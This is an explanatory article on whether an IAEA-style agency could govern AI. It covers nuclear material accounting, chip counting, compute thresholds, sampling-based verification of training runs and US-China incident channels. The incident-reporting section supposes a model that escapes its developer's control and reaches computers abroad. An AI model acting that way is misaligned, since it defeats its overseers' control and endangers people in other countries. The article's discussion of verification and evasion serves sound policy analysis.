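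Inspectors check a country's material in roughly the way auditors check a warehouse:

*missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, three kilograms are missing. The gap might be a measuring error, but it would worry the agency, which treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The method works less well at very large plants. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and dust samples.

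The IAEA cannot force its way into a building, seize material or close a plant. If its governing board finds that a country has broken its agreement, the board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. Iran stopped co-operating with inspectors after Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. After Iran stopped co-operating, the agency could no longer check where that uranium was.

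The agency's worst known failure was in Iraq. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of Iraq's main nuclear research centre and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enrichment in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter, some of them on the same site. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

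In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. Signatories must declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but Iran has not.

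### Altman's agency and forum

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He particularly wanted such a body to be able to respond quickly. In July he proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards and assess risks. As in Eisenhower's bargain, the forum would provide the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

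Many governments might accept this bargain. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations for a UN meeting on AI in July, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. But the bargain gives the US leverage only if countries cannot get similar technology elsewhere. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters began to agree on common conditions for sales. No such agreement exists for AI, and China promotes open models, which anyone can download without accepting conditions. It has also proposed a new AI organisation, which 29 countries have signed up to.

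Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, object that Altman's plan leaves out the UN, where every country has a seat. Both served on a UN advisory body on AI. They want an international agency that would support common testing standards, collect evidence and help governments build expertise, without licensing every model. Willing countries could start it without waiting for the US and China, but those two countries train most leading models, so the agency would have little to inspect until they joined.

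Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) uses finance as a model for enforcing AI standards. In 1989 the G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The task force has no police, but banks become wary of dealing with any country on its blacklist. The commentary also cites the capital rules of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, which national regulators enforce. It wrongly dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis (central bankers founded it in 1974), but the error doesn't affect the point about enforcement. For AI, governments could require cloud companies and chipmakers to refuse to serve developers that broke the standards.

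The US government would have to lead Altman's forum but does not want one. On 23 September, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards. Altman also wanted fast incident reporting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The French foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about AI did not justify constraining it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

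### Counting chips instead of uranium

Making nuclear material takes large plants, and inspectors can weigh the product. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could not keep an inventory of model weights, because anyone with a copy can make another in minutes and the original owner still has theirs.

An international AI agency could count the most advanced chips, since very few companies can make them and large training runs need thousands. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel found the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover most of the largest machines.

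The table shows roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips, first sold in 2022, a developer would need for a 100-day training run. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |

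A country could hardly hide the largest of these, but the smallest would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A significant quantity of plutonium stays at eight kilograms, but developers need fewer chips for the same ability as methods improve, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres.

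Smuggling makes the count less reliable too. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^25 operations in under two months.

Inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could compare a sample with the developer's records. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a secret run and inspectors checked 50 at random, the chance of missing every chip used for that run would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it used only 100, the chance would be about 60%. The method would not find an undeclared data centre, and Iraq deceived the IAEA by using undeclared sites. Inspectors would need something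 like the Additional Protocol from the start, with access to undeclared sites and records of chip sales and electricity use.

Chip inspections could therefore help enforce limits on the largest training runs and on running huge numbers of AI agents, since both require many chips. Inspections could do little about a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and China began with a smaller step. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and both governments then confirmed that they would set up a channel for such incidents. They would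 also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House announced a regular AI dialogue, with the next meeting due by November.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither country has made clear which AI incidents it would have to report or what it would have to disclose about them. The nuclear field offers a model. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted what had happened only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to report any accident whose radiation could cross a border, including its time, place and likely cause. A similar convention for AI could cover a model that escapes its developer's control and reaches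 computers abroad, as well as the theft of model weights that could be used for serious cyberattacks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such a promise would be hard to verify, because an inspector examining a drone could not tell whether its software would wait for a human order in a war.

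The US tightened its chip controls in the same week, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and that China has ordered few because it is building its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. But as China's factories improve, American sales records will cover fewer of its chips, and counting the rest will require China's consent. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
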